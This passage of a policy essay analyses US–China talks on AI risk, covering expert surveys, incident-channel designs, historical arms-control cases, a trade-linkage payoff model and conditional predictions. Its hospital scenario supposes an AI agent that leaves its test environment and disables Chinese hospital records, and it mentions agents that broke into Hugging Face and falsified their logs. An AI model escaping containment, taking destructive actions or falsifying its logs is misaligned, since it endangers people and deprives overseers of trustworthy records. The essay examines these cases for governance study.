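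Companies, universities and safety researchers understand the most advanced AI systems, but governments have to manage a crisis. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not have this problem, because naval officers had both the facts and the authority to act on them.

The two navies also met often enough that they regularly had small complaints to raise. No AI incident between the United States and China is publicly known to have required a call between the governments. Unless officials use the new channel for routine matters, they may have to learn how to use it during an emergency.

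### What former officials thought possible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, surveyed 13 experts before the September 2026 summit. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks about it. Each expert rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 on their value in reducing serious risks and on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress.

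Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II and safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were AI's role in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats, biosecurity controls on models, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

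With only seven participants, one official changing a rating from 1 to 5 would have raised the group's average by 0.57 points, or 14 per cent of the scale's range. That could easily move a topic across the 50 per cent line. Kimmel does not explain how the ratings were converted to percentages. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and had no matching group of former Chinese officials.

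The difference between the two groups is more convincing than the choice of the top two topics, because it appeared on almost every question. But the same 13 people answered every question, so the twelve topics are not twelve independent tests. The former officials may know better how talks with China fail, or they may be too quick to expect AI to follow the pattern of older subjects. The survey is a useful guide to what experienced negotiators would try first, but not a reliable measure of the odds of success.

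Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. However, the documents were collected in April 2024, and one of the main American texts was an order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. Similar wording can also hide different aims. Kimmel notes that "secure and controllable" AI, a phrase Xi Jinping used in July 2026, can mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

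### Designs for a channel

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two designs for US–China talks on AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, proposes a narrow, voluntary channel between civilian agencies. The agencies would use it routinely so that it works in an emergency. The State Department might run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government. China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese end. Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue with military as well as civilian subgroups, which would also review incidents afterwards.

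Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often suggest the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model. It dates from a 1987 US–Soviet agreement, and the American and Russian centres are open around the clock. They carry routine messages, including notices of missile launches, so their staff get practice outside crises.

The earlier cases give each feature of these designs some support and some reason for doubt:

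| Feature | Case that supports it | Case that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | US–China maritime talks resumed in 2024 | China declined a call on the defence link in 2023 |
| Civilian agencies | Climate talks resumed 14 months before defence talks | China had suspended the climate talks too |
| Voluntary, with no limits | The US–Russian military line in Syria lasted | US–China nuclear talks stopped after one meeting |
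| Routine use | Launch notices outlasted the suspension of New START | China suspended the regular maritime talks in 2022 |
| Separate talks on chips | Moscow separated the INF talks from missile defence in 1987 | China tied climate talks to Taiwan in 2022 |
| Technical delegations | Naval officers kept up their annual reviews | American scientists suspended their own seminars in 1980 |
| Track II in reserve | Experts passed a warning to the Pentagon in 2020 | Retired officers had to postpone a meeting in 2010 |

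Routine use looks like the most valuable of these features, because it could give both governments something to lose. Civilian control helps less than one might expect, because although military contacts with China are unusually fragile, naval and military lines were among the most durable in the US–Russian cases.

Keeping chips out of talks on AI safety is harder than it was in the spring, because the AI dialogue now belongs to an economic channel. Its first session took place within the trade consultations, and Global Times reported that China would stay in close contact with Washington on follow-up work under those consultations. Kimmel wants to leave export controls to economic channels, and MacCarthy and Schonander also want them off the agenda. But assigning chips to trade officials no longer keeps the issue away from the people discussing AI.

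Xiao also suggested avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. Washington did the opposite with its chip rule of 16 November. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety three days later, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry's threat of countermeasures, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, concerned the chip rules, not the AI talks. This is encouraging evidence that the talks can be kept apart from the rivalry, although both presidents were trying hard to get along at the time. The pressure could grow, since the new rules have slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Gulf News.

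MacCarthy and Schonander propose pairing technical experts with senior officials on both delegations. This makes sense because China is cautious about letting junior officials speak without approval. Track II talks could continue if the official ones stopped. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Xiao adds that researchers need to know that attending will not make later travel harder for them.

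### A hospital network during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose China has suspended military talks over Taiwan and both countries have sent warships to the area. A customer is using an American company's AI agent to look for software flaws. The agent leaves its test environment and disables patient records at several hospitals in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, so doctors there cancel operations. Chinese investigators trace the attack to rented servers in Singapore and then to an American model.

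An American message explaining the accident could fail at six points:

1. The company has to notice what its agent has done. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended.
2. The company has to tell its government. Its lawyers may want to investigate before it admits a fault that could lead to lawsuits.
3. Officials have to decide that the event belongs in the channel. It fits Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident, because a malfunctioning AI system has endangered lives and requires an urgent, large-scale response. But they would exclude questions of attribution and attacks attributed to a state. Beijing would most want to know whether the US government was responsible.
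4. Someone in Beijing has to take the message. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call on the existing defence link needs 48 hours' notice, so the new channel would need staff on duty at all times. China would probably be more willing to listen than it was after the balloon incident of 2023, because here it would fear an attack, as it did in 2020.
5. Chinese officials have to believe the message. The company's logs may not settle the matter, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified theirs. Fuller technical evidence could also reveal how the American model works.
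6. The message has to reach whoever is deciding how to respond. During a Taiwan crisis that would include generals, but a civilian channel would end at the foreign ministry or the internet regulator. This is a good argument for the military subgroup that Godek and Elmgren propose, even though China often cuts military contacts first.

If each step independently had an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole sequence would work about 26 per cent of the time. The first three steps take place inside the United States, so Washington could improve them through reporting rules and exercises without any agreement with China. Beijing could do the same for its own companies.

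The fifth step is difficult because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate, and that they expect an innocent government always to deny this and a guilty one to deny it 90 per cent of the time. After a denial, they should still put the chance at about 47 per cent.

Practical help would give them better evidence than assurances. The United States could get the company to shut down the agent and give the hospitals what they need to restore their records. If an innocent government would always do this but a guilty one only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 9 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the channel should carry repair instructions and offers of help as well as assurances.

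If a Chinese agent disabled an American hospital, the fourth step would change. Washington would want an explanation, but Chinese officials might wait for their leaders' approval before giving one. The country harmed has a strong reason to call the one responsible, which may prefer to wait.

### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. Each government would improve safety for its own reasons, whether or not the other did the same, so neither would have much to cheat on. But each could also ignore what it heard, so the talks could go well without making any model safer.

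R Street also favours talking but warns against signing anything. It cites Japan's departure from the naval treaties and the secret Soviet breach of the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet case is the stronger warning, because nobody could check what the laboratories were doing. Japan gave notice in 1934, so the other naval powers had two years to prepare before the limits ended, and their later treaty let them respond to Japanese shipbuilding. The naval record therefore supports careful exit terms more than it supports avoiding agreements.

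The most ambitious of these proposals is in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank. The think tank wanted the September session to discuss slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. It proposed an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It argues that China's leaders would want this even without trusting Washington if they feared that a rushed American model could cause chaos in China and threaten their rule.

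That is a plausible motive, but a shared fear does not let either side check that the other has slowed down. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The presidents announced nothing on pacing when they met later that month. The proposal to publish safety research is more practical because it could work even if only one country did it. The United States did something similar in 1962 when it publicly described its nuclear weapon locks. Methods that require close access to a model would be harder to share this way, just as the later, more complex locks were.

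Critics of Beijing think it uses talks to delay changes it dislikes and to look responsible while conceding little. Elmgren and Koh also expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part. China's record on military talks gives them reason to. But China joined the AI talks in 2026 while the chip controls were still in force. The safest response is to keep the channel useful enough to both sides that neither can demand concessions for taking part.

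China suspects that Washington uses safety to justify containment. In an early September post, China's state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the two sides distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition. It also said that the United States should apply any rules to its own companies before asking China to restrict Chinese models. The Center for American Progress answers that Washington had already restricted some American models more tightly than open Chinese ones. This weakens China's complaint about safety rules but not its complaint about chips.

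American supporters of the talks have given Beijing another reason for caution. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This need not prevent an exchange, since China would learn about American models too, but it does mean that the first sessions should deal with incidents and testing methods that reveal little about either side's best systems.

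### Linkage as a commitment

A serious argument against keeping AI completely separate is that both governments would have more reason to keep an AI promise if breaking it also put a valuable trade deal at risk. In 1988 Washington refused new nuclear arms agreements until Moscow dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar, and this helped end its violation of an existing treaty.

The repeated game used earlier shows how this could work. As before, T is the payoff from cheating, R from mutual compliance and P from mutual cheating, and the threshold is the least weight on next year's payoff at which a government keeps its promise. In this example, cheating on either agreement ends both:

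| Agreement | T | R | P | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI promise alone | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Trade deal alone | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both, linked | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.44 |

A government that values a benefit next year at 65% of the same benefit this year would break the AI agreement if it stood alone, but would keep both agreements if they were linked.

Linkage can also undermine a promise that would hold by itself. Suppose the AI promise has an R of 3 and a threshold of 0.5, but a tariff dispute cuts the trade deal's R to 1. The threshold for the linked agreements is then about 0.67. The same government would abandon both, although it would have kept the AI promise if it had not been linked to the trade deal.

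Linking a promise to trade is therefore most useful when the promise is tempting to break and easy to check. A government would gain little by breaking an agreement on an incident channel, so tying it to trade adds risk for almost no benefit. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is hard to check because, according to TechRadar, the governments have yet to decide which operations count as "major". A trade penalty is no use if nobody can tell when a government has broken its word.

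### Leaving an agreement to limit AI

Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP (in an article carried by The Straits Times) that a treaty limiting AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If one became possible, the parties would have to decide in advance how it could end. Finke examines a hypothetical agreement between China and NATO members to cap the computing power used to train a model.

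The agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties did not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke bases the notice period on how quickly an outside power might catch up. The fastest build of a leading data centre so far took about four months, although the fastest planned build of a gigawatt centre would take 12. Four months would be a fairly short notice period, since about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites had notice periods at least that long.

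The notice required by a withdrawal clause would give the remaining parties time to prepare, but it would not protect them from secret training or from a suspension without notice like Russia's in 2023. Finke would leave out the clause if no outside power could build advanced AI, partly because the United States and North Korea used such clauses controversially. The INF and New START cases suggest keeping it, because a government that wants to leave can cheat or stop complying even without the clause, while a lawful exit gives the others a warning.

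A fixed cap would also restrain AI less each year, because better methods and data improve models without more computing power. Finke acknowledges that companies could prepare for a burst of training as the five years ran out. A better agreement would, like the naval treaties, let the parties raise the cap after consultation if an outside power exceeded it. That would give them an alternative to ending the agreement, provided they could find out what the outsider was doing.

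### Predictions

The fourth Trump–Xi summit of 2026 was due in Miami in December, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Another friendly meeting would be weak evidence of how the AI talks would fare in a crisis, so the predictions below set harder tests. Their odds are rough judgements based on the earlier cases, and each applies only if its condition is met.

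| Condition | Prediction | Odds | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious Taiwan crisis before 2028 | At least two more official AI sessions by the end of 2027, despite disputes over chips | 75% | Fewer than two sessions |
| China suspends military talks over Taiwan | China also postpones or suspends the next AI session | 70% | The session takes place on schedule |
| An American AI agent causes serious damage in China during such a crisis | Chinese officials accept an American message within a day | 60% | They refuse it or do not answer |
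| The channel carries no routine messages before its first serious incident | Neither government uses it within 48 hours of learning about the incident | 65% | Either government uses it within that time |
| No AI disaster seriously harms both countries before 2029 | No binding US–China limit on AI training or capabilities by the end of 2028 | 95% | The two governments sign one |

The second prediction is less certain than the events of 2022 alone would suggest, because in 2024 China halted the nuclear talks over Taiwan but kept the maritime ones. The prediction is also the best test of the idea that governments keep the arrangements they would soon miss. If the AI session went ahead during a Taiwan crisis even though the talks had given China nothing it needed, that would be evidence against the idea. If China cut off a channel that was sending it useful warnings about software flaws every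 week, the evidence would be stronger.
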